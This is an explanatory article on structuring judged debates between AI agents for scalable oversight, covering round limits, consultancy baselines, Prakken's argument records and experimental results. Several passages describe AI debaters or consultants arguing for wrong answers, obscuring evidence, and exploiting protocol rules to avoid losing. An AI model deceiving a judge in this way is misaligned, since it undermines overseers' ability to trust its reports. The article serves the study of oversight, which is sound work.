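# How to structure a debate between AI agents: rounds, argument records and round limits

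## What is a judged debate, and what does its protocol fix?

In a judged debate, two or more AI agents argue over a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides based on what they said. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers study debate mainly because people will want to check the work of AI systems on tasks where they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and a second system with an incentive to find fault with the first might help them do so. The protocol fixes who speaks when, what a contribution may contain, and how long the argument runs before the judge has to decide.

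### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest form of the game. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins. The instruction to the judge might be to pick whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. Debate in this sense is mostly a way to train systems, and after training a user can take the answer without the argument.

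Debate is meant to extend human feedback to tasks that people cannot reliably judge alone. A person can teach a system by demonstration when the task is easy, and by judging its attempts when the task is hard to do but easy to recognise, such as a robot doing a backflip. When judging is also hard, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point the flaw out, but it may be wrong, and the person may be unable to tell. In a debate, the systems keep challenging each other's claims until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for any given setting. If the claim holds, honest argument should be the winning strategy, and an analogy with complexity theory suggests that a quite limited judge could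 then supervise very capable agents.

The running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one agent believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments, so it leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from the result only if both agents chose strong moves along the way. For the same reason, an agent is not allowed to change its answer. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

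The vacation debate illustrates most of the vocabulary. A claim is a statement that a debater wants the judge to accept. Evidence is what the debater offers to support it, and this debate has none, because Bob gives only his word for the two-week passport. "Alaska" and "Bali" are openings, the statements that debaters make before they have any rebuttal to answer. The passport objection is a rebuttal, a statement that answers something the other side has said. A turn is one contribution by one participant, and a round is complete when every participant has had a turn. The transcript is the record of all the turns, and it is often all the judge has to go on.

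Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment without any language. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. Each agent named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and sided with the honest agent on 88.9% of the images when the debaters picked the six pixels. Requiring both agents to name a digit first helped the honest agent a lot. When the liar did not have to do so, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for it, the honest agent's share fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, it fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. The agents' advantage over the judge was that they saw more of the image, and this extra information stood in for superior thinking, as it does in many later experiments.

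### Debate without a judge

Much of the literature on "multi-agent debate" does not study judged debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model answer a question independently. They then showed each copy the others' answers, asked it to update its own, and repeated this step. In one problem, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent changed its answer to 560, and one step later to 595.

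This is a consensus debate, with no separate judge and no winner. The prompt tells agents to change their answers, whereas doing so loses the vacation debate. Du and colleagues wanted more accurate answers, while the 2018 proposal was meant to produce answers that a weaker party could supervise. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) note in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that some researchers call the consensus kind "deliberation". Their experiments show its characteristic failure, in which agents prefer agreeing with a peer to challenging the peer's bad reasoning.

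The line between judged debate and consensus debate is not always clear. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. In some designs, agents argue tit for tat while a judge manages the exchange and extracts a solution. How to interpret a result depends on who produces the verdict. A result about rounds in a consensus debate describes how answers move among the agents, and it may not carry over to a judge who has to choose between two advocates who won't give way.

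### Consultancy, the usual comparison

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a condition without an opponent, to test whether having an opponent helps. A single expert argues for one of two answers, the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. RLHF trains the model to sound right if the raters cannot tell true from false.

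With human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies. Consultants obscuring the relevant evidence accounted for 52% of the errors in consultancy. When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a difference with AI debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in debates and 78% in consultancies, while AI judges reached 76% and 54%.

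This kind of consultancy is a weak baseline, though. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% by design, whereas a real model under RLHF may be right far more often. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge this and add an open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway. Their judges found these consultants about as convincing when they had chosen the wrong answer as when they had chosen the right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use the open version as their main baseline. Debate beat it on three of their five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge and made no difference on the other two.

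In the double consultancy of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two experts each write a five-turn case without seeing the other's, and the judge reads both. If debate beats double consultancy, the gain comes from the experts' replies to each other rather than from having a second opinion. The consultancy-like protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) is meant to remove persuasion from the decision. Acceptance depends only on whether a claim passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

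### Hidden and visible source material

The accuracy figures from Michael's and Khan's teams come from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Only the debaters can read the story. Because the stories are science fiction, general knowledge hardly helps the judge, who depends on the debaters' arguments and on short quotations that the software has checked against the text. In two earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and co-workers on the same kind of question, judges could look at the story, but only for a short time, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out.

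In the other kind of task, the judge and the debaters see the same material, such as a mathematics problem with two candidate answers, and the debaters' only advantage is ability. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate generally led to better verdicts than the judge's unaided guess, though the weakest judge gained nothing, and every judge did best when given the article itself. Debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when nothing was hidden.

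So part of debate's success on QuALITY comes from the debaters showing the judge passages it lacked. Elasky and colleagues make this argument and therefore test on programming and logic puzzles, where the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer and has to verify it. This difference also affects how many rounds a debate needs, because extra rounds can reveal new facts from a hidden text but can only add argument about a text the judge already sees.

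*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results of the second kind with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with no privileged source text. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results for AI judges were mixed, with one model improving and others getting worse.

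### The choices in a protocol

Two experiments described as "debate" can have little in common except a judge. A designer first settles the order of turns. In a simultaneous round, as in Khan and colleagues, both debaters write at once and see only earlier rounds. In a sequential round, the second speaker has also read the first speaker's latest speech. Michael and colleagues use simultaneous openings and alternating turns afterwards. Their judge sees neither opening speech until both are submitted, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal which one it is.

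The protocol also sets what a turn can contain. Khan and colleagues give each model a private scratchpad and a quotation tool that marks a quote as verified only if it matches the text. Carro and colleagues require each debater to keep to one coherent line of argument, since models trained for truthfulness might otherwise drift into saying the same thing in different words. Another rule determines whether debaters choose their sides. In the 2018 game they do, and both may defend the same answer, but most experiments assign the sides. Elasky and colleagues use an intermediate design in which one agent proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it.

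Length limits save reading time and can also reduce bias in judging. Khan and colleagues allow each of two debaters 150 words per turn and a single consultant 300, so three rounds of either format total at most 900 words. This equalises how much the judge reads and reduces the tendency of AI judges to favour the longer argument. Carro and colleagues cut turns to 100 words to hold people's attention. Michael and colleagues allow 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, so the two debaters together can reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round.

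That figure is also why the number of rounds must be limited. With enough rounds, the debaters could quote the entire story, and the judge would no longer be a non-expert. Three rounds is common, and Khan's, Kenton's and Carro's teams all use it. Michael's team instead lets the judge stop the debate at any point and penalizes each continuation.

The judge's role ranges from reading a finished transcript to steering the debate with questions. Kenton and colleagues left out judge questions because Khan's team had seen no improvement from them. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judge asks questions and, after each round, states a probability for each answer, which the debaters can see.

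Scoring follows from that. The 2018 game has only a win and a loss. Michael's judge receives

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times it chose to continue. The logarithm makes honest reporting the best policy on average. A well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure expects to score about −0.72 before the length charge, and one who is 90% sure about −0.47, so moving from the first state to the second is worth roughly five extra rounds. Each debater receives the logarithm of the final probability on its own answer, with no charge for length, since a charge would give a losing debater a reason to lose faster.

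### How papers count rounds

A round usually means one turn per agent, so three agents produce twelve utterances over four rounds, as in *When Order Matters* (2026). The agents do not necessarily respond to each other. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) has a comparison condition where agents take turns for two rounds but read only their own earlier output.

A larger problem is that some authors count the opening as a round and others do not. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed judges only one argument for each answer. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice gives a solution, Bob criticises it, Alice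 replies, and the judge decides, so Alice speaks twice and Bob once. Among consensus debates, *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) numbers the initial answers as round 0, while *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) numbers them as round 1. The last column below always counts the opening so that the cases can be compared.

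| Work | What happens before the verdict or vote | The work's own count | Rounds, opening included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, first study | One argument for each answer | Single turn | 1 |
| Irving and colleagues, vacation example | Alice's answer, Bob's answer | Two rounds | 1 |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Solution, critique, rebuttal | Three turns | 1½ |
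| Parrish and colleagues, second study | Arguments, then counter-arguments | Two turns | 2 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Answer and critic's stance, then two speeches each | One answer round, two speech rounds | 3 |
| *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* | Answers, then two revisions | Three rounds | 3 |
| Wynn and colleagues | Answers (round 0), then two revisions | Two rounds | 3 |
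| Du and colleagues, main experiments | Answers, then one or two revisions | Two rounds | 2 or 3 |

The entry for Du and colleagues is ambiguous because their text starts a "round of debate" after the initial answers, while their illustration labels those answers "Round 1". In the 2018 paper, a round is a single statement by one agent, so its "n rounds" correspond to about n/2 rounds in most later experiments.

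## What does an argument record contain, and what can be computed from it?

A transcript shows the order in which the debaters spoke. That is enough for the vacation debate, where each statement answers the one before it. Once a debater can return to an earlier point or raise two objections in one turn, the judge has to figure out which reply answers which objection, and may get it wrong.

Researchers who formally model legal and everyday argument dealt with this problem well before language models could debate. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) has each speaker name the earlier contribution they are answering. A program can then work out at any point whether the opening claim still stands, without interpreting the text of the debate.

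### Prakken's dialogue framework

The framework covers persuasion dialogues, in which a proponent defends a single claim and an opponent challenges it. In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is very safe. Olga asks why, and Paul says that it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it does but argues that the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported on airbags expanding without cause. Paul accepts that the newspapers reported this, but replies that it proves nothing, since newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then switches to a different argument, that the car is not safe because its maximum speed is very high.

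Each contribution is a move with four parts:

$$m = (\text{identifier},\ \text{player},\ \text{speech act},\ \text{target})$$

The identifier is the move's number in the sequence. The player is the proponent (P) or the opponent (O). The speech act consists of an action and its content, such as "claim: the car is safe". The target is the identifier of the move being answered, and the opening move has target 0 because it answers nothing. For example, Olga's last move is number 8 and its target is number 3, Paul's airbag argument, with four other moves in between.

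Every reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it. These are the options in Prakken's basic system:

| Speech act | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim something | Ask why | Concede the claim |
| Ask why | Give an argument for the claim | Retract the claim |
| Give an argument | Ask why a premise is true, or give a counterargument | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
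| Concede | None | None |
| Retract | None | None |

Asking why a claim is true counts as an attack, even though it gives no reason against the claim, because the other player must then argue for the claim. Conceding or retracting a claim ends that line of dispute, so nobody can reply to either move.

### From moves to records

A debate between language models can manage with something simpler. An argument record can keep the identifier, speaker and target as they are, and replace the formal speech act with two fields of ordinary text, one for the claim and one for the evidence. Take the vacation debate, with Alice's "Alaska" as record 1 and Bob's "Bali" as record 2. Alice's passport objection becomes:

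| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 3 |
| Speaker | Alice |
| Claim | The traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali |
| Evidence | (empty: Alice gives only her word) |
| Rebuttal target | 2 |

A field for the type of reply is useful because attacks and surrenders affect the result differently. A model that writes "fair point, but" has probably surrendered one point and attacked another, so it should file two records. Olga makes both kinds of reply when she concedes the point about the airbag and then attacks the argument based on it.

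How much a debater puts into one record affects how easily an opponent can defeat it. Suppose Paul wants to mention both the airbag and the brakes. If he makes them two premises of one argument, Olga can defeat the argument by defeating either premise, but if he files them as two separate answers to her "why?", she has to defeat both. This is because Prakken's rules treat the premises of an argument as jointly necessary and separate replies as alternatives. A language model that puts three independent reasons into one record therefore lets its opponent defeat the whole argument by defeating any one of them, so the instructions should limit each record to one line of reasoning.

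The opening also needs adjusting, because Prakken's opponent only has to cast doubt on the proponent's claim, whereas most judged debates have two debaters with rival answers. A designer can treat the second answer as an attack on the first, as Irving and colleagues in effect do when they count Bali as a sufficient reply to Alaska, or can give each answer its own tree of replies. With two trees, both answers or neither may stand, and then the program can't name a winner.

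### What a program can check

A program can catch several kinds of mistake from the fields alone. The target must exist, so a model can't cite record 14 in a debate with only nine records. The target must also come before the reply and belong to the other side, since Prakken does not let players reply to their own moves. The program can also check that the speaker had the turn and that the type of reply fits its target, which rules out attacking a concession, for example.

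Prakken also bars a player from giving the same reply to the same target twice and from attacking a point after conceding it. A program can enforce both rules when the speech acts are formal. With free text, it catches only verbatim repeats, so a model can repeat an objection by rewording it. Even with formal speech acts, the rules allow a player to use an old argument against a new target.

Prakken's definition assumes that only one player speaks at a time, so simultaneous rounds, such as those of Khan and colleagues, need a different test for "earlier". When two debaters write at once, the program still stores their records in some order, so record 6 may follow record 5 even though its author had not seen record 5. The check should compare rounds instead of identifiers, and accept a target only if it comes from an earlier round.

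If every record passes the check on order, the records form a tree. Each record except the opening has exactly one target, and the target has a smaller number. There is therefore only one path back from any record, and the numbers fall along it, so it can't loop and must end at the opening, the only record without a target. Two openings produce two trees. If a protocol let one record attack several targets, branches could merge, but there would still be no loops.

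None of these computations use the content of the arguments, so an agent can name record 3 as its target and then write about something else. Prakken gives the example "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round", which a court would reject as irrelevant but which could still be a relevant move in his purely structural sense. A person or another model has to read the reply to judge whether it addresses its target.

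### Three ways to attack an argument

A rebuttal target identifies the argument under attack, but not the part of it that the attacker disputes. In an example from Prakken's *Argumentation without arguments*, the proponent argues for lowering taxes because this increases productivity, and cites a professor of macroeconomics who says that it does. The opponent replies that the professor has political ambitions and is biased. This is an undercutting attack, because the opponent accepts that the professor made the statement but denies that it supports the conclusion in this case. The opponent also argues that taxes should stay where they are because lowering them increases inequality. This is a rebutting attack, which argues for the opposite conclusion without disputing the original reasoning. A premise attack would deny one of the argument's starting points, such as the claim that the professor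 is an expert in macroeconomics.

How the proponent can usefully answer an attack depends on its kind. If the opponent denies a premise, the proponent can offer support for it. If the opponent undercuts the argument, the proponent needs to explain why the exception doesn't apply or cite a second expert who has no political ambitions. If the opponent rebuts the argument, more support for its premises doesn't help, because both arguments may have true premises and still reach opposite conclusions, so someone has to weigh them against each other.

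Formal systems weigh arguments by distinguishing attack from defeat. One argument attacks another if the two conflict, and defeats it if it is also at least as strong. Two equally strong arguments with opposite conclusions therefore defeat each other. The standard for strength depends on the subject, and debaters can argue about that too. In Modgil's framework for persuasion dialogues, agents argue about the preferences that decide between conflicting arguments.

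Prakken allows a counterargument as a move only if it defeats its target according to the underlying logic. A system that stores arguments as ordinary prose has no such logic. It can have a judge weigh each attack as it arrives, or it can treat every attack as successful until someone answers it. The second option keeps the calculation automatic, but it gives a weak objection as much weight as a strong one.

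### Evidence that a program can verify

The evidence field lets a program check part of an argument's content. For example, Khan and colleagues' quotation tool detects when a debater invents a passage from the hidden story.

Matching a quotation against its source requires keeping the quoted words separate from the debater's commentary on them. A very strict matching rule can reject a genuine quotation because of a curly apostrophe, while a loose one can accept a quotation that is missing a "not". Storing the passage's position helps the other debater find it and check the surrounding text.

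A match proves only that the words are in the source. The inference drawn from them is still open to an undercutting attack, like Paul's when he concedes that the newspapers printed the report but denies that it proves anything. A debater can quote a character's lie as though it were a fact in the story, or stop one sentence before the narrator corrects it, and the software will still verify the quotation. The opponent has the same text, though, and can quote the correction.

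Checked quotations also help with a weakness of the framework, which lets a player question the premises of every new argument without end (why is the car safe, why should we believe it has an airbag, and so on). Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, suggests two remedies for this filibustering. One is to give the dialogue a context, a set of facts that neither side may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a lawsuit. The other is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the premise instead of just asking about it. A verified quotation can work like an entry in the context. Once the program has found the quoted passage, it can refuse any challenge to the passage's existence, so the debaters don't have to use a round on it.

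Checking quotations adds little when the judge can see all the material, but the program may still be able to check other evidence. In a debate about code, for example, the field could contain an input that an agent claims will make the code fail, and the program could run the code on that input.

### One reply or several, now or later

Protocols differ in how much of the tree they let debaters build. In a unique-reply protocol, each move can receive only one reply in the whole debate. In a multiple-reply protocol, a debater whose objection fails can go back and try another. Protocols also differ in whether a debater must answer the previous turn at once or may do so later.

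Under the strictest combination, each player makes one move per turn, the move must answer the last one, and no player can reply to the same move twice. The tree is then a single chain, much like the path in the 2018 game. Olga could not raise the maximum speed in such a debate, because she has already used her one reply to the airbag argument. She would have to defend the newspapers or give up. Prakken thinks the right degree of strictness depends on the setting. A strict protocol keeps the players from wasting time when it is short, while a looser one lets them explore alternatives and repair their mistakes when they have more time.

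In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken shows the drawback of a strict protocol by running the car conversation through a system by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud. Their protocol gives the players almost no choice of move and ties what they may assert or accept to what they believe. Its dialogues are short and always terminate, but at most one side gets to develop its arguments. With some settings, the conversation ends after Paul's claim and Olga's reply. In the best case for Olga, she states her newspaper argument but never the one about the maximum speed.

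A unique-reply protocol can also be unfair because it blocks objections that only become possible later in the debate. Suppose Paul opens with argument A, Olga attacks it with B, and Paul defeats B with C. In making C, Paul asserts something new, which combined with a premise of A may give Olga a much better objection to A. She could not have made this objection before Paul made C, and she can't make it now because she has used up her reply to A. Catching an opponent in a contradiction between two turns is an objection of this kind, so the protocol can stop an honest debater from exposing an opponent who is making things up.

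Postponing replies is also useful because some turn out to be unnecessary. Olga never answers Paul's point about unreliable newspapers, and she doesn't have to if her argument about the maximum speed succeeds. In a plain transcript, her silence could look like an admission that she has no answer. With rebuttal targets, anyone can see that she attacked the airbag argument in a different way and that the point about newspapers no longer affects the outcome.

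### Computing the status of an argument

Prakken calls a move "in" if it stands and "out" if it is defeated. The rule refers only to the replies that the move has received:

$$m \text{ is in} \iff m \text{ has been surrendered to, or every attacking reply to } m \text{ is out}$$

A move is in if no attack on it stands, so a move without replies is in. It is out if even one attack stands, however many others have failed.

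The clause about surrender covers players who give up. In the 2006 version of the car conversation, Paul finally admits he was wrong and retracts his claim, which counts as a surrender to Olga's question "why is your car safe?". The question is then permanently in, regardless of his other replies to it, and his claim is out.

Arguments need a finer rule, because a player may concede one premise and dispute the rest. An argument counts as surrendered to only when the other player concedes its conclusion. Olga's admission that the car has an airbag concedes a premise, so she can still attack the argument that the airbag makes the car safe. (Prakken's formal definition has a second clause which, read literally, would let any concession protect an argument. That can't be the intention, since he says elsewhere in the paper that it makes sense to attack one premise after conceding another, and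 the 2006 review mentions that the simple rule needs refining for just this case.)

A reply always has a higher number than its target, so a program can compute every status in one pass from the last record to the first. When it reaches a record, it has already computed the status of every reply to that record. Prakken proves that a finite dialogue has exactly one assignment of statuses. An endless chain of attacks would have two, one with all the odd-numbered moves in and one with all the even-numbered moves in.

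The table lists the car conversation move by move. Concessions have no status of their own, so O4 and P6 do not appear in the fourth column.

| Move | Content | Target | Moves that are in afterwards | Paul's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | My car is safe | none | P1 | in |
| O2 | Why is it safe? | P1 | O2 | out |
| P3 | It is safe, since it has an airbag | O2 | P1, P3 | in |
| O4 | Concedes the airbag | P3 | P1, P3 | in |
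| O5 | It is not safe, since newspapers report airbags expanding without cause | P3 | O2, O5 | out |
| P6 | Concedes that the newspapers reported this | O5 | O2, O5 | out |
| P7 | That proves nothing, since newspapers are unreliable on this | O5 | P1, P3, P7 | in |
| O8 | It is not safe, since its maximum speed is very high | P3 | O2, P7, O8 | out |

If the debate stops after P7, then P7 is in because nobody has answered it. P7 attacks O5, so O5 is out. O5 was the only attack on P3, the airbag argument, so P3 is in. P3 answers O2, Olga's "why?", so O2 is out and Paul's claim stands.

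Now suppose the debate stops one move later, after Olga makes the speed argument, O8. O8 attacks P3 directly and has no replies, so it is enough by itself to put P3 out, even though P7 is still in and the newspaper argument is still out. Olga's "why?" no longer has an answer that stands, so Paul's claim about his car is out.

A judge can use this calculation to find which disputes still matter. Prakken defines the "winning part" of a dialogue as a set of moves that is enough to give the claim its current status. After O8, the winning part consists of P1, O2, P3 and O8, so a judge who finds the speed argument in O8 convincing can ignore everything about newspapers. If the judge finds that argument weak, they can remove O8 and run the calculation again. This brings back the airbag argument, and the verdict then depends on whether Paul's dismissal of the newspapers was justified.

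### The connection to grounded semantics

The status rule is closely related to a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi, 2023) gives the labelling version: an argument is in if all its attackers are out, out if at least one attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. Several labellings can satisfy these conditions, and the grounded semantics picks the most cautious one. The procedure for finding it labels every argument without attackers as in, labels whatever those arguments attack as out, and repeats with any argument whose attackers are now all out. Whatever remains is undecided, such as two arguments that attack each other and have no other attackers. A tree has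 no loops, so nothing in it stays undecided, and if nobody has surrendered, the grounded labels of the moves are the same as Prakken's statuses. Prakken also proves a result for finite dialogues without surrenders in which the players have made every counterargument they could build from the premises already stated. In these dialogues, the proponent is winning exactly when the defended arguments justify the claim under grounded semantics. Real debaters will often miss some of those counterarguments, and then the side that is ahead is not guaranteed to be the one that the logic supports.

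### The current winner and the relevance rule

Philosophers who study these dialogues usually let them end when the opponent concedes the opening claim or the proponent retracts it. But a stubborn player can nearly always raise another objection instead. Prakken therefore defines a winner at every point where the dialogue might stop: the proponent if the opening claim is in, and the opponent if it is out. A debate with a round limit needs a rule like this because the limit may arrive in the middle of a dispute.

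The same calculation can keep the debaters on the subject. Under the relevance rule, a player may attack only if the attack changes the status of the opening claim. A concession or retraction is relevant if an attack at the same place would have changed that status. Prakken adds a rule that the player who is currently losing has the turn and keeps it until he or she takes the lead. Each turn then consists of any number of relevant concessions or retractions, followed by at most one attack. The whole car conversation satisfies both rules.

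Suppose Olga had questioned whether the car has an airbag, and Paul had withdrawn the airbag argument and cited good brakes instead. His claim would then depend on the brakes. If Olga argued that airbags are dangerous, she would break the relevance rule because the status of his claim would not change. She would have to challenge the argument about brakes or find another objection. An argument about airbags could become relevant again if Paul later returned to his airbag argument.

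Under the strict rule, a player can't add a second objection as a backup, because the first has already put the player ahead. Prakken's weaker version permits it. An attack is weakly relevant if it gives the speaker a new way to win or takes one away from the other side. Olga could then raise the newspapers and the maximum speed in the same turn, and Paul would have to defeat both. Prakken recommends the weaker version for settings like parliamentary debates, where the parties can't interrupt and have to answer everything in the previous speech. Most debates between language models also work this way.

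When the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the current winner is a poor guide to the verdict. Under the strict relevance rule, every turn that ends in an attack leaves its speaker ahead, so the debater with the last turn wins unless they have no legal attack left. The last speaker also wins any debate that consists of a single chain of attacks. The last statement is in because nobody has answered it, the one before it is out, and the statements keep alternating back to the opening, so every statement by the last speaker is in. In the car conversation, Paul wins if the limit is seven moves and Olga wins if it is eight.

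An unanswered argument carries more weight if the other debater could have answered it and chose not to, as when an agent resigns in the vacation debate. When a round limit ends the debate, the other debater has no chance to answer the arguments still open, so the protocol needs a separate way to treat them.

### What the status leaves out

An argument's status depends on who answered whom, not on who is right. If Paul says his car has an airbag when it doesn't, and Olga never questions it, the premise stands. The framework does not require players to believe what they say. Prakken compares their public commitments with those of a guilty suspect who pleads innocence, and in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* he acknowledges that players can lie and can avoid losing by continuing to attack. He thinks a designer can leave a good deal to reason and convention when the players are people. He expects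 self-interested software agents to search every possibility the rules allow in order not to lose, which is a fair description of a language model trained to win debates.

Recording attacks only on earlier arguments also hides ties. The airbag argument and the speed argument have opposite conclusions, so each attacks the other. If they are equally strong and nothing else bears on them, grounded semantics leaves both undecided. But the record shows only the speed argument attacking the airbag argument, because Olga spoke later, so the speed argument stands until Paul replies. He could reply by repeating the airbag argument, and Olga could then repeat hers. The claim's status would flip each time, even though neither had said anything new.

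Another difficulty is that an attack affects only the branch where it occurs. Suppose a debater relies on the same quotation in two branches and withdraws it in one after the opponent shows that it is out of context. The argument in the other branch still stands until the opponent attacks it there too. Prakken discusses an example with this structure and suggests extra conventions, such as forbidding players to defend statements they have already retracted. A program could flag other records that contain the same quotation, though it would miss paraphrases.

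Finally, some good arguments work only if the speaker doesn't have to declare their target in advance. In Prakken's example of a cross-examination, a witness says that the suspect was at home with her that day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student and whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and she says yes to both. He then asks whether students aren't all away during the summer holiday. The first two questions attack nothing the witness has said, and if the prosecutor had been required to declare their purpose, he would have revealed his plan to her.

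## Do explicit rebuttal targets make debates better?

Declared targets let a program work out which arguments still stand. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether they also help a judge reach the right verdict. A literature search found no experiment in which judges read the same debates with and without declared targets. Researchers could do this fairly easily by running each debate once and hiding the targets from half the judges. They would need a second set of debates, written without targets, to find out whether having to declare a target changes what the debaters argue.

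Elasky and colleagues ran the closest controlled test on judges, comparing full debates with debates that stopped after the openings. On the three model pairings where debate helped, the judges gave the same verdict in both formats 94–99% of the time, and the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain over consultancy. The experiment didn't vary whether rebuttals named a target, but if rebuttals hardly change the verdict, naming their targets can't change it much either. That may not hold when the judge can't see the text being debated and so depends more on the debaters.

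There is better evidence that language models struggle to follow the structure of a plain transcript. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) took debates in which annotators had mapped which arguments attacked or supported which, removed those links, and asked four models from 2024 to rank the arguments by strength. They compared these rankings with the ranking from a formula that uses the links. With a plain instruction, the average rank correlation on short debates was only 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. With the same examples, the correlation was lower on longer debates: 0.43 for an act of *Twelve Angry Men* with 11 arguments, 0.28 for one with 33, and 0.33 for one with 39. The models never saw the links, so the study doesn't show that displaying them would have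 helped.

### The Grounded Debate Protocol

The most detailed experiment on making agents declare what they are answering used a consensus debate. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, had three copies of a model answer medical questions independently, read each other's answers, and answer again, with a majority vote at the end. Their Grounded Debate Protocol (GDP) changes only the prompts. Each agent has to write its reasoning in labelled fields:

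| Field | Content | Round |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | One specific clinical assertion that could turn out to be false | Both |
| GROUND | A named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim | Both |
| STANCE | AGREE, DISAGREE or EXTEND toward a specific claim by another agent, with a one-sentence reason | Second only |

An agent that disagrees must also give a ground of its own. Agents are also instructed to change their answer only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or see a more compelling ground from another agent. The protocol needs no extra model calls and uses about 9% more tokens. Its fields resemble those of an argument record, except that STANCE identifies its target by a description in words rather than by an identifier.

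Wang and Yang wanted to fix a problem with agreement. In their illustration, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat, but each explains the drug by a different mechanism, and the three mechanisms exclude one another. A majority vote would hide this. Their measure, CARA, therefore looks only at agents who chose the winning answer and compares their reasoning. It splits each explanation into steps and scores a pair of steps $r$ and $s$ as

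$$\text{align}(r,s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } P(\text{contradiction})>0.7\\ \cos(\mathbf{e}_r,\mathbf{e}_s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A small language model estimates the probability of contradiction. The vectors $\mathbf{e}_r$ and $\mathbf{e}_s$ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each step. Each step's score comes from its best match in the other agent's explanation. The final score is the average of these scores in both directions, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

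The experiment used 500 four-option questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set of US medical licensing questions, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, whose questions have about 7.5 options on average. The main model was Qwen 2.5 72B. Wang and Yang compared GDP with an ordinary debate in the style of Du and colleagues and with a vote among three independent answers.

| System | Alignment, MedQA | Alignment, MedThink | Accuracy, MedQA | Accuracy, MedThink |
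|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 0.895 | 0.895 | 83.8% | 41.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 0.892 | 0.881 | 84.2% | 41.5% |
| GDP | 0.952 | 0.953 | 81.4% | 39.1% |

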